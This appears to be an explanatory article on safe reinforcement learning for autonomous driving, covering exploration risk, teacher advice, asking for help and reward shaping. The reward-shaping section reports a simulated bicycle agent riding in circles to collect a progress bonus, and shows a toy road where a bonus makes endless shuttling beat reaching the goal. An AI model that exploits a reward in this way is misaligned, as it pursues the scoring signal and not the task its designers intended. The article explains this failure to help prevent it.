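# Reward shaping and apprenticeship learning for training safe driving policies

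## Why learning to drive by trial and error is slow and dangerous

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error, without being given the right answers. The agent tries an action, observes the result, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Over many repetitions, it comes to prefer actions that lead to higher total rewards. This approach suits tasks where behaviour is easier to judge than to prescribe. Driving appears to be one of them, because anyone can tell whether a car arrived without hitting anything, while hand-written rules for every manoeuvre tend to fail in heavy traffic. However, an agent that starts with no knowledge learns what a crash is by crashing, usually many times.

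A teacher can make trial-and-error learning faster and safer. The teacher may be a person, a simple controller or another trained model. It can suggest actions, add extra rewards for good driving (reward shaping), record demonstrations from which the agent infers what good driving is (apprenticeship learning), or take control when the car is close to danger. How much these methods help depends on the problems the agent would have without a teacher.

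### A three-lane highway

*HELP* (Subramanian, 2010), a master's thesis on how people can teach machines, uses a simulated highway small enough to describe completely. The highway has three lanes and an off-road strip on either side. The learner's car travels at constant speed among oncoming cars, and at each step it can move left, move right or stay in its lane. Subramanian's states record the car's lane, whether it has left the road and whether it has hit another car. Adding the gap to the next car (short, medium or long) helps, so that a typical state is "middle lane, short gap".

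Researchers write such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s'|s, a) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s', a reward r for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. On the highway, the reward might be −100 for a crash and a small positive number for each second of clean driving. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and action. The state "middle lane, short gap" doesn't quite satisfy this, since a driver who noticed a lorry in the left lane two seconds ago knows something the state leaves out. The usual solution is to include more information in the state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 25 numbers for the position, speed and heading of the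 car and four neighbours, plus four more for things like the target lane.

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … The discount factor γ determines how much later rewards count. A crash ten decisions away counts about 35% as much as a crash now if γ = 0.9, and about 90% as much if γ = 0.99, the value Yan and colleagues chose.

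### Learning from crashes

Q-learning is the simplest algorithm that does the job. The agent keeps a table with one entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, its running estimate of the return after taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a' available in the next state, and the learning rate α scales the correction. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α = 0.5. The agent stays in the middle lane with a short gap and crashes. The crash ends the episode, so the sum includes no future value, and the entry for "stay" drops to −50. A second identical crash lowers it to −75.

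One crash is therefore enough to make "stay" the worst-rated action in that state, but it changes only one entry of the table. The same mistake in the left lane is a separate entry, so the agent has to crash there too. The agent is also slow to learn which earlier states lead to a crash. Suppose the car is boxed in, so that all three actions end in a collision. The maximum over next actions stays at 0 until the agent has crashed once under each of the three. Only then can it begin to rate the state one second earlier as bad, when moving into another lane was still possible. One of the conditions Subramanian lists for Q-learning to find the best policy is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, which, taken literally, includes the fatal ones.

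The agent needs an exploration rule to try actions it does not currently favour. The most common is ε-greedy, which picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value (the greedy action). *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) describes most such rules as "blind to the risk of actions". Suppose the car makes one decision a second, and one state in 50 contains an action that causes a crash. The car then faces 3600/50 = 72 dangerous decisions an hour. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the agent picks the crashing one at random with probability 0.1/3, or one time in 30, which gives 72/30 = 2.4 crashes an hour. Even a perfect greedy policy would not lower this rate, because these crashes come from random actions rather than wrong Q-values.

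Lowering ε to 0.01 reduces crashes to about one every four hours, but it can also make useful sequences of actions much harder to discover. If the car can reach an exit only by moving right three times in a row, and the table still favours "stay" each time, random choice at ε = 0.1 produces that sequence about once in 27,000 attempts, or seven and a half hours of continuous driving. At ε = 0.01, it does so about once in 27 million attempts, or more than 300 days. Undirected exploration relies on the same random actions that cause crashes, so making crashes ten times rarer makes this discovery a thousand times rarer.

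Driving experience is slow and dangerous to collect, so it is useful to learn from it more than once, and Q-learning allows this. Its update uses the value of the best next action, whatever action the agent took next, so a stored transition (s, a, r, s') stays usable after the policy that produced it has changed, or even if another driver produced it. This is called off-policy learning, and the deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network, depends on it. The agent stores transitions in a replay buffer and trains on random samples, which also breaks up the correlation between successive moments of the same drive. On-policy methods learn only from what the current policy does. Replay reduces the number of crashes an agent needs to learn the same thing, but it does not reduce the number of crashes per hour, which still depends on ε.

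### Three measures that come apart

A claim that a method makes learning "better" can mean that the agent learns faster, crashes less while learning, or crashes less after training. Readers can easily mistake a result about one of these for a result about another.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) gives the standard measures of how much a learner gains from starting with outside knowledge. The jumpstart is the gain in initial performance, and the time to threshold is how much sooner the learner reaches a chosen return. The survey also discusses whether the time spent acquiring that knowledge should be counted or ignored, which matters for any kind of teaching. An agent that learns in an hour from demonstrations that took a week to record is fast only if the recording time is ignored. Yan and colleagues measure speed as the number of steps until the return reaches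 90% of its peak, but a method with a low peak can reach that level quickly.

Training violations are the crashes, road departures and other forbidden events that happen while the agent is still learning. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) recommend measuring the cost rate, which is the sum of all safety costs during training divided by the number of steps. This allows comparison between runs of different lengths, but they acknowledge that a long run can hide a bad start. For a car, the total also matters. At 2.4 crashes an hour, 20 hours of practice result in 48 crashes, and halving the practice time at the same rate prevents 24 of them. Faster learning can therefore make training safer, provided the car does not also drive more recklessly. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) accordingly uses two separate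 safety measures: how much closer to the permitted cost the learner starts, and how many fewer interactions it needs to become safe.

Researchers measure the finished policy's crash rate in test drives, normally with exploration switched off. An off-policy learner drives differently in these tests than in training, so *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) reports training cost and test cost as separate curves. For the on-policy methods in the same comparison, the two costs are identical.

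How far apart the measures can drift is clearest in the merging task of Yan and colleagues, where a car joins a highway from a ramp in simulation:

| Method (merging task, Yan and colleagues) | Training episodes without collision | Test episodes without collision | Test merges completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 0.0% | 97.3% | 59.3% |
| Rule-based expert overrides unsafe actions | 94.2% | 48.2% | 89.3% |
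| Adjustable penalty for unsafe driving | 84.6% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Yan and colleagues' own method | 100% | 100% | 89.8% |

Letting an expert override the learner (a form of takeover) gives much better results than plain DQN during training, but much worse results on collisions at test. One plausible reason is that the expert kept the learner out of situations it later had to handle, though the experiment does not isolate this. Yan and colleagues call the training measure a collision-free rate in one place and a number of collisions in another, but only a rate fits values between 0 and 1. The 97.3% also does not show that learning by crashing works in general, because in their two-lane task plain DQN again crashed in almost every training episode and then drove only 8.6% of test episodes without a collision. Nor does a low crash rate show that a policy can complete its task. When the task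 was to leave the highway, the policy trained with the expert avoided collisions in 97.8% of test episodes but completed the exit in only 0.1%.

Driving agents can also take different amounts of training to reach similar crash rates. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) compares ways of choosing difficult traffic situations for an agent to practise on, and counts the training steps until the crash rate falls below 16%. Three of the variants finished with crash rates between 14.7% and 14.9%, but one needed 692,842 steps to pass the threshold and another needed 913,249. The best variant improved on the baseline in both respects, passing the threshold in 564,274 steps instead of 950,002 and finishing with a crash rate of 11.8% instead of about 16%. Neither the step count nor the final crash rate measures how many times the agent crashed during training.

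### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as maximising expected return while keeping performance reasonable or respecting safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This definition includes methods that address safety only during learning or only during deployment. Their survey groups methods by where the designer intervenes.

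One branch of safe reinforcement learning changes the agent's objective. The agent may maximise the worst possible return instead of the average, subtract a measure of risk from the return, or maximise the return subject to a constraint. This makes sense because an agent optimises what its reward contains. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), an agent trained directly in a car-racing game spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached the top return. It still drove on the grass at times afterwards because it was trained to maximise return, not to stay on the track. According to García and Fernández, however, most methods in this branch aim for a safe final policy but accept ordinary random exploration during training. Methods with explicit constraints are a partial exception because they confine exploration to what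 the constraints allow.

The price of such constraints shows up in the tests by Ray and colleagues, who trained simulated robots to cross cluttered spaces without touching hazards. When they added an adjustable penalty to a standard learner, the final policy's excess of unsafe contact over the permitted level fell to 2.6% of the unconstrained learner's. The cost rate over the whole of training fell only to about a quarter, and so did the return. (Part of the gap between the two safety figures comes from the yardsticks, because the first counts only contact above the limit and the second counts all of it.)

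The other branch leaves the objective unchanged and changes how the agent explores, either by steering it with a measure of risk or by bringing in outside knowledge. García and Fernández think the agent needs some outside knowledge to avoid disaster altogether, because otherwise it has to visit a dangerous state before it can label the state dangerous. They distinguish three uses of this knowledge. A designer can initialise the learner, for instance by filling in the Q-values from a teacher's recorded drives. A designer can also derive a policy from demonstrations offline, by learning a model of how the vehicle responds and then finding a good policy within the model. Finally, a teacher can give advice while the agent explores, either when the teacher chooses to or when the learner asks for help.

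Initialisation reduces accidents. García and Fernández cite grid-world experiments in which well-chosen starting values drastically cut the number of times the agent ran into an obstacle. They nevertheless hold that initialisation cannot prevent later accidents, because the agent must keep exploring to improve, and exploration takes it into states where its initial knowledge doesn't tell it how to act. The highway calculation gives a second, independent reason. Even with perfect Q-values for every state, the car still crashes 2.4 times an hour if ε stays at 0.1.

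Demonstrations have a similar limit. Learning from them offline is safe, but the agent can learn only what the teacher's skill and the recorded situations allow, and if it tries to go beyond them, it is exploring again. García and Fernández therefore argue for advice during exploration, because something has to act at the moment of danger, however well the agent was prepared. This approach assumes a teacher who is available, attentive and right, and their survey notes that constant monitoring may take too much time or money.

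### What a simulator changes

Nearly all the crashes so far happened in simulation. Ray and colleagues call dangerous exploration there "usually not concerning", and this holds strongly for driving, since a simulated collision requires only a restart and some computing time. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) examined around 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source simulator with realistic towns, traffic, weather and sensors. More than 80% of them rely on model-free methods, which learn without building a model of the road and often need a great deal of experience. A learned simulator can serve the same purpose as CARLA. The racing study above also trained agents entirely inside one, so they had no unsafe moments in the real environment during training.

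In a simulator, violations during training injure no one and matter mostly because they slow learning. The finished policy still has to work on a road, and Delavari and colleagues list the transfer from simulation to reality among the open problems. The highway experiments of Yan and colleagues show how much simulated driving can differ from real driving. Their agent read the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle from the simulator's records, so it never had to cope with a car that a sensor had missed. Its top speed was 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres an hour, in traffic that started at about 20. A collision-free score under those conditions is evidence about the learning method, but rather weak evidence that the policy would be safe on a motorway. Ray and colleagues expected that the difficulty of simulating human behaviour would eventually push training into the real world,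 where crashes during exploration can injure people.

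## Teachers who suggest actions, and learners who ask for help

In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it facts about its surroundings and goals instead of rewriting it. Action advice is a much narrower version of this idea. While the learner practises, a teacher suggests one of the actions available to it in the current state, such as "move left". Teacher and learner can use different algorithms and describe the road differently, as long as they share a set of actions.

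### What an expert's choice adds

Utgoff and Clouse (1991), in *Two Kinds of Training Information for Evaluation Function Learning*, distinguished two sources of information for a program that learns to judge states. One is the payoff that eventually follows a sequence of decisions, which Q-learning also uses. The other is the choice an expert makes in a given state. That choice has no numerical value and shows only that the expert prefers one next state to the alternatives, but a program can learn a lot from it.

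Suppose the program rates a state x by a weighted sum of its features, H(x) = w·F(x), and the expert, who could move to B, C or D, picks C. Then H(C) should be greater than H(B), so w·(F(C) − F(B)) > 0, and likewise for D. The program can compute the features, so each choice gives it inequalities in the weights w, and it corrects w whenever one of them fails. It only has to put the states in the right order, whereas a program that learns from payoffs has to find the right value for every state, and sometimes no set of weights gives all of those values.

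Utgoff and Clouse tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another. A brute-force search for the best move served as the expert. The program that learned from payoffs corrected its temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the gap between its estimate for a state and the estimate implied by what comes next. A third program learned from both the expert and the payoffs.

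| Training information (Utgoff and Clouse) | 3 disks | 4 disks | 5 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs only | 1,308 weight adjustments | 10,301 adjustments | Never learned the shortest solution |
| Expert's choices only | 5 adjustments, 7 questions | 9 adjustments, 30 questions | 11 adjustments, 31 questions |
| Both | 35 adjustments, 6 questions | 131 adjustments, 14 questions | 409 adjustments, 24 questions |

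The combined program consulted the expert only when its previous TD error was larger than 0.9, so the expert dominated early training and dropped out as the estimates improved. Utgoff and Clouse like this property because later learning from payoffs can correct a human expert's mistakes. They also note that the errors may grow for a while after the expert stops advising, which brings the expert back and can block the improvement that would have followed. The rule is also risky for a car because it calls the expert only after a large error, and the event that produced the error may be a collision.

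### A person who watches

A year later, the same two researchers let a person decide when to help a reinforcement learner (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992, *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning*). The learner normally follows its own developing policy while the person monitors it. When the learner gets stuck, the person suggests an action. The learner carries it out and learns from the reward that follows, as it would after an action of its own.

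Sheppard and Salzberg (1994), in *Bootstrapping Memory-Based Learning with Genetic Algorithms*, report that when the learner's performance stopped improving, Clouse and Utgoff reset its eligibility traces and then had the teacher supply actions. The learner was an early actor-critic, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates the return from each state. Both components keep eligibility traces, which are fading records of recent states and actions that determine how far back credit for a new reward spreads. Without the reset, some of the credit for the teacher's success would have gone to the learner's own unsuccessful actions just before it.

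Treating a suggestion as the learner's own action has a less obvious cost, which Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, identified. The suggestion changes the actor only through the TD error

δ = r + γV(s') − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return from s. If δ is positive, the action went better than expected and becomes more likely. If δ is negative, it becomes less likely. Early in training, however, the critic is usually wrong. Suppose a teacher makes the car brake behind a queue, braking costs a reward of −1, and the critic still rates every state at 0. Then δ = −1, and the learner becomes less inclined to brake, because it never experienced the collision that the braking prevented. Rosenstein and Barto accept that this arrangement may suit someone who trusts the critic more than the teacher, in which case the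 advice is just another source of exploration. For safety advice to a beginner, that is the wrong way round.

A human teacher may also be unable to keep up with the learner. In *Exploiting Qualitative Knowledge to Enhance Skill Acquisition*, Baroglio objects that in many tasks no human expert can monitor the learner, because the relevant information is a rapid stream of forces and speeds. Some designers slow the task down. According to García and Fernández, an interface by Thomaz and Breazeal pauses for 1.5 seconds at every learning step so that the teacher can type a message. Such pauses are possible in a simulator but not on the road, where a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 45 metres in 1.5 seconds.

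Baroglio's own solution automates the adviser. The person supplies only a description of the goal, such as "keep the pole upright", which is enough to judge behaviour but doesn't specify what to do. At each step, the program takes the learner's planned sequence of actions, generates random variants, predicts their results with a model of the world, and applies the variant that best fits the description. It then trains the learner on the difference between that variant and the original plan. On the standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, this learner first succeeded after roughly 300 attempts. When it was also trained on the mirror image of each lesson (a pole falling left as well as right), it needed only between 20 and 40. These figures assume a perfect model of the cart, and no perfect model of traffic exists.

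One of Baroglio's side results matters more for driving. In some runs, the learner got worse when it kept training during a long successful attempt. As the pole's swings became smaller, the learner trained only on small swings and forgot how to recover from large ones. The expert who overrode the learner in Yan and colleagues' merging task may have had a similar effect.

### Lessons and rules

Single suggestions use up the teacher's time quickly, so several researchers looked for advice that the learner could reuse. Lin (1992), in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, compared eight reinforcement-learning frameworks to find ways to learn harder tasks faster. In the versions with a teacher, the advice is a lesson, a complete sequence of actions that the learner replays internally. García and Fernández describe two replay schedules. In one,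 after each episode, the learner replays several lessons drawn at random from the last 100 it experienced, with recent ones exponentially more likely to be chosen. In the other, it also replays lessons the teacher gave earlier.

The learner goes through each lesson backwards, as Baroglio explains, which carries the reward to the early moves in fewer passes. Suppose a car can reach the exit only by moving right three times in a row, with a reward of 100 at the end, a learning rate of 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If every Q-value starts at 0, one backward pass raises the last move to 50, the middle one to 0.5 × 0.9 × 50 = 22.5, and the first to about 10. One forward pass changes only the last move, and the learner needs three of them before the first move has a higher Q-value than the alternatives. Random exploration almost never finds this sequence, but a single lesson contains it, and the learner can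 replay the lesson without driving.

A learner can do well even with a poor teacher if it learns only from the teacher's successes. Sheppard and Salzberg trained a simulated aircraft to evade two missiles by storing examples and copying the action from the most similar stored state. When the aircraft learned from its own lucky escapes, its success rate never got much beyond 45%. It escaped in 50–80% of engagements when it instead stored only the successful escapes of a genetic algorithm, a method that improves a population of plans by selection. The genetic algorithm itself escaped in just 2–10% of engagements, so producing these examples meant losing the aircraft at least 90% of the time.

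A rule applies to more situations than a lesson does. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners*, Maclin and Shavlik present RATLE, a system that lets a teacher interrupt training at any point and type IF-THEN rules, including rules with several steps. On the three-lane highway, the teacher might type "IF the gap ahead is short AND the left lane is free THEN move left". RATLE translates the rule into part of the learner's neural network. Roughly, it adds a unit whose weights make it active only when both conditions hold, and connects that unit so that it raises the rating of "move left". Because the rule now consists of ordinary weights, further training can strengthen it, narrow it or gradually remove it.

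Maclin and Shavlik found that good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at whatever stage of training the teacher gave it, and that giving more advice later produced further gains. Higher reward doesn't necessarily mean fewer crashes during training, particularly since the learner can still unlearn a safety rule by experimenting.

García and Fernández trace how the form of such rules changed. An early type specified that an action's Q-value should be high or low. A later type specified only that one action was better than another, for example that a player in a simulated ball game should hold the ball rather than pass it when the nearest opponent is at least 8 metres away. They consider this the more natural way for people to give advice. Utgoff and Clouse had made the same point in 1991. People usually know which option they prefer but rarely know its expected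 return.

Language models look well suited to giving this sort of advice, because they can read a description of traffic and answer with a manoeuvre. *LA-RL* (Shu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model as the learner. The system describes the positions and speeds of nearby cars in text and passes this to SmolLM2, a small model with 135 million parameters. One small network attached to the model gives the probabilities of moving left, moving right and staying in lane, and another estimates the return. Reinforcement learning then adjusts both networks and the model's last layer. A separate planner converts each manoeuvre into steering and acceleration while trying to keep a safe distance. The closest thing to advice is a fixed line in the prompt that encourages active lane changes. The system's good results on a simulated highway are therefore weak evidence about advice, and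 the variants that Shu and colleagues tested change the reward and the planner but keep the language model.

### A controller that steers while the learner practises

Rosenstein and Barto wanted advice to work even while the critic is wrong. In their supervised actor-critic, the teacher is typically a simple controller that can already do the task, though not well. It influences the vehicle and the learner separately. The action that reaches the vehicle is a blend:

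a = k(a_A + a_E) + (1 − k)a_S

Here a_A is the actor's action, a_E is a small random deviation for exploration, a_S is the supervisor's action, and k is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the learner's autonomy. If the supervisor chooses a steering angle of 10 degrees, the actor chooses 30, the deviation is 4 degrees and k = 0.25, the vehicle steers 0.25 × 34 + 0.75 × 10 = 16 degrees. At k = 0 the supervisor has full control and exploration stops.

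The actor's weights w change according to

w ← w + α[kδa_E + (1 − k)(a_S − a_A)]∇π_A(s)

where α is a step size and ∇π_A(s) is the direction in which the weights increase the actor's output. The term kδa_E is trial and error: if a random deviation went better than expected, the actor shifts towards it. The term (1 − k)(a_S − a_A) is imitation, and it pulls the actor towards the supervisor's action whatever the sign of δ. In the braking example, this learner would move towards braking from the start, although its critic still rates every state at 0.

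Rosenstein and Barto's main test is the closest to driving of these early experiments. A simulated ship has to reach a goal across a water current and can change its heading every 25 seconds. The supervisor always points the ship straight at the goal. The ship gets there, but the current makes the trip take 1,111 seconds, compared with 536.6 on the best route. They let k grow in parts of the map the learner visited often and decay in parts it rarely visited, so the learner could have full control in one place and very little in another. With the supervisor's help, the ship reached the goal on the first trial, which reinforcement learning alone had practically no chance of doing. The learner improved rapidly over roughly the first 100 trials and then slowly approached the best time.

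They also tried a simpler schedule, in which the supervisor steered for the first 1,000 trials while the learner trained on what happened, and the learner then steered alone. Once it took over, the learner did much better than under the gradual schedule. Its total reward was lower, however, because the ship followed the supervisor's slow route for the first 1,000 trials.

The supervisor protects the vehicle as well as teaching the learner, but only while k is small, and its protection is limited by how well it can drive. The ship was in open water with nothing to hit, so the experiment does not test how safe the blend is. Blending can be dangerous for a car even when each action would be safe on its own. If the supervisor would pass an obstacle on the left and the learner would pass it on the right, the average of their actions steers the car straight into it. Rosenstein and Barto also describe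 a version that avoids averaging by using k as the probability of taking the learner's action. They credit Benbrahim and Franklin with another alternative, in which pre-trained controllers called "guardians" modified the learner's commands to a walking robot only when those commands violated a limit.

The supervisor can also be a person. In a simulated task where a robot arm inserts a peg into a slot, an operator at first controlled the arm entirely by mouse, and after 5–10 trials the learner could propose movements. The operator stayed in charge and nudged the arm when it headed for the wrong slot, since the learner had no information about which slot was correct. Rosenstein and Barto report that the operator's input could quickly undo what the learner had gained by trial and error, a problem they hadn't solved.

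### Letting the learner decide when to ask

A teacher who watches the learner has to do so continuously and guess what the learner doesn't know. Alternatively, the learner can ask for help. Clouse did much of the early work on this approach. In *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*, Clouse (1996) used the term "apprentice learning" to mean learning from a trainer's actions, which is different from apprenticeship learning. García and Fernández describe his Ask for Help algorithm as one in which the learner requests an action, performs it, and updates from the resulting reward. Clouse tried two rules for when to ask.

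Under uniform asking, the learner asks for help on a fixed percentage of steps, spread evenly over training. Under uncertainty-based asking, it asks when its highest and lowest Q-values in the current state are nearly equal, on the theory that similar values mean it does not know which action to choose.

García and Fernández point out that this theory fails in mazes. A wrong turn in a well-connected maze adds only the steps needed to come back, so the true Q-values are close together. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 100, γ = 0.99, and a correct step has a Q-value of 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 81.8. A step in the wrong direction adds two steps to the route, so its Q-value is about 80.2. A learner that knows the maze perfectly may therefore never stop asking for help. The rule can also keep a learner from asking when it needs help. After its first crash from the middle lane, the highway learner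 rates "stay" at −50 and the two untried actions at 0. Because this gap is wide, the learner doesn't ask, even though it knows nothing about the untried actions.

The gap between Q-values measures how much the choice of action matters, not how sure the learner is. On the highway, this makes the uncertainty rule less protective than asking at random. The car in the earlier example makes 3,600 decisions an hour, 72 of them dangerous, and crashes 2.4 times an hour even with perfect Q-values. If it asks at random on 10% of steps, it asks 360 questions an hour, about 7 of them at dangerous moments, and the crash rate falls to about 2.2. If it asks only when its Q-values are close together, it asks on stretches of open road where every lane is fine. In a dangerous state, one action leads to a crash rated at −100 and the other two are harmless, so the Q-values are far apart and the learner doesn't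 ask. It continues to explore and still crashes 2.4 times an hour.

The teacher can use the same gap. Researchers often model the limit on a teacher's advice as an advice budget, a fixed number of suggestions for the whole of training. A teacher with good Q-values of its own can save its suggestions for states where the Q-values of its best and worst actions are far apart. On this highway, 72 well-placed suggestions an hour would prevent every crash that comes from exploration, provided the learner always follows them. The uniform rule used five times as many to prevent about one crash in ten. But the teacher has to watch all 3,600 decisions to find those 72, so if the teacher is a person, a budget based only on suggestions leaves out most of the work.

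Torrey and Taylor combined the two points of view. In their 2012 algorithm, as García and Fernández summarise it, the teacher is most likely to give advice when much more confident than the learner, and less likely to as the learner's confidence grows. This spares a competent learner unnecessary interruptions, but, as in the maze, the method works only as well as the measure of confidence it uses.

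### Asking in unfamiliar states

García and Fernández used a different sign of danger in their own method, PI-SRL. People benefit from help in unfamiliar situations, and the PI-SRL learner likewise calls the teacher when the current state is unlike any it knows. It keeps a case base, a memory of states it has visited safely, each stored with the action it took and an estimate of the state's value. If the nearest stored state is further away than a threshold θ, the learner treats the risk as maximal and follows the teacher. Otherwise, it relies on its memory.

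Unlike the gap between Q-values, this distance shrinks with experience, so a learner that practises in a limited set of situations eventually stops asking for help. García and Fernández acknowledge that the sharp threshold is a weakness. A car that has practised at moderate speed and gradually goes faster gets no help until the distance exceeds θ, and by then it may be too late to brake. Their later version, PR-SRL, replaces the threshold with a smooth curve, so the probability of following the teacher rises as the distance grows. Distance is still only a proxy for danger. By this measure, an empty road with unusual markings looks risky, while a junction the learner has crossed a hundred times looks safe, even if a random exploratory action there would cause a crash.

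Other methods in their survey judge danger more directly but require more from the designer. Hans and colleagues call a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold, and their teacher follows a policy that maximizes the lowest future reward. Geramifard and colleagues check each action before the learner takes it and substitute the teacher's action if the check fails. This check requires a definition of the forbidden states and at least a partial model of how the vehicle responds.

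### A guarantee when mistakes are permanent

None of these rules comes with a proof that the learner will stay safe. A learner may face two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with nothing to tell them apart. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A learner that must find out by trying cannot guarantee a good result. Most mathematical guarantees in the field avoid the problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it to the start, but Plaut and colleagues note that a car cannot make up for a crash, however well it drives afterwards.

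Their learner can ask a mentor, who responds with the action the mentor would take in the current state. They measure success by regret, defined here as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state minus the total the learner earns. They want both the average regret per step and the share of steps on which the learner asks to approach zero as the time horizon T grows.

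The algorithm resembles PI-SRL. At each step, an ordinary learning method proposes an action. The learner then searches the states where it previously asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If the nearest of these is further away than a threshold, the learner asks, does what the mentor says, and stores the answer. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action. Matching the action improves on checking only whether the state is familiar, because a similar state in which the mentor braked does not count as evidence for overtaking. In familiar states the learner also asks at random from time to time and trains on the answers, so Clouse's uniform asking supplements the distance test.

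The proof is demanding because a small average risk is not enough. A learner that avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 at each decision has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it over 10,000 decisions, which is less than three hours of driving at one decision a second. Plaut and colleagues show that the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor approaches zero as the horizon grows. From this they derive the main result, that both the average regret and the rate of asking for help approach zero even when some errors are permanent and there are infinitely many states.

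The result depends on strong assumptions because, in general, a learner must either ask constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, as Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in an earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn from a limited number of answers. Depending on how simple the class is, the result may also require a limit on how strongly the next state can concentrate on a few possibilities. What the mentor does in one state must be nearly as safe in similar states, an assumption they call local generalisation. The learner must also be able to tell how far the present state is from earlier ones.

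Most of these assumptions would be hard to meet in driving. The mentor has to respond before the car acts. Plaut and colleagues suggest a backup driver as a possible mentor, but a driver who can respond within a second must already be watching the road, so keeping questions rare frees up less of the driver's attention than one might expect. The mentor's policy is also assumed to be a fixed function of the state, while a human driver may pass a cyclist with plenty of room one day and wait behind the same cyclist the next day.

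Local generalisation fails if two states look alike but need opposite actions, as when they differ only in the colour of a traffic light. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would place such states far apart, and that the learner needs only a measure of distance under that encoding, not the encoding itself. That seems right for a traffic light, but it doesn't help when the sensors miss a cyclist, because the dangerous state then looks exactly like a familiar safe one.

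The number of quantities that describe a state is a more basic obstacle. With n quantities, the bound on the share of steps at which the learner asks for help shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) after T decisions, ignoring constants. For n = 2, the bound is 10% after a million decisions, or about twelve days of driving at one decision a second. For the 29 quantities that Yan and colleagues used for their highway car, it is 79% after the same number of decisions, and lowering it to 1% would take 10¹²⁰. These are worst-case limits, and a learner in ordinary traffic might ask far less often, but the proof doesn't guarantee that. The mentor whose driving the learner must match may also crash.

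## Reward shaping and when it leaves the best policy unchanged

A designer can write guidance into the reward before training starts, so that no teacher has to be present to suggest actions while the learner practises. Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, trace this idea to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted a rat to push a lever. A rat may take a very long time to do that by accident, so Skinner rewarded any movement towards the lever.

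In reinforcement learning, a shaping reward F(s, a, s') is an extra reward for moving from state s to state s' with action a. The agent learns from the sum r + F, where r is the task's own reward. If a car's only task reward comes at its destination, F might add a small reward for every metre of progress. Because the agent maximises r + F rather than r alone, shaping can lead it to a policy that does worse on the task itself.

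### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent then rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each lap, it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost nothing while riding away.

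This behaviour can occur even on a short road with cells 0 to 4. Reaching cell 4, the goal, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9. From cell 3, finishing gives a return of 10, and moving back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever gives 0.

Now the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move. Finishing from cell 3 is then worth 13. The car can instead move back to cell 2, which earns nothing, then forward to cell 3 for a bonus of 3, and repeat. The first round trip is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and each later one is worth 0.81 times the one before, so the total is 2.7/(1 − 0.81) = 2.7/0.19, or about 14.2. This is more than 13, so the best policy for the shaped reward never reaches the goal.

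### Paying for changes in potential

The bonus fails because the car can earn it again after undoing its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state, and the agent receives

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The potential works like height on a hillside. The agent gains reward by climbing and loses it by descending, and a loop returns it to its starting height. On the road, let Φ be three times the cell number, except at the goal, where Φ is 0 because the episode ends there. Moving back from cell 3 to cell 2 now yields 0.9 × 6 − 9 = −3.6, and moving forward again yields 0.9 × 9 − 6 = 2.1. Shuttling between the two cells forever is worth (−3.6 + 0.9 × 2.1)/0.19 = −9, while finishing is worth 10 + 0 − 9 = 1.

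| Return from cell 3 | Task reward only | Bonus of 3 per forward move | Potential of 3 × cell number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10 | 13 | 1 |
| Shuttle forever | 0 | 14.2 | −9 |
| Advantage of finishing | 10 | −1.2 | 10 |

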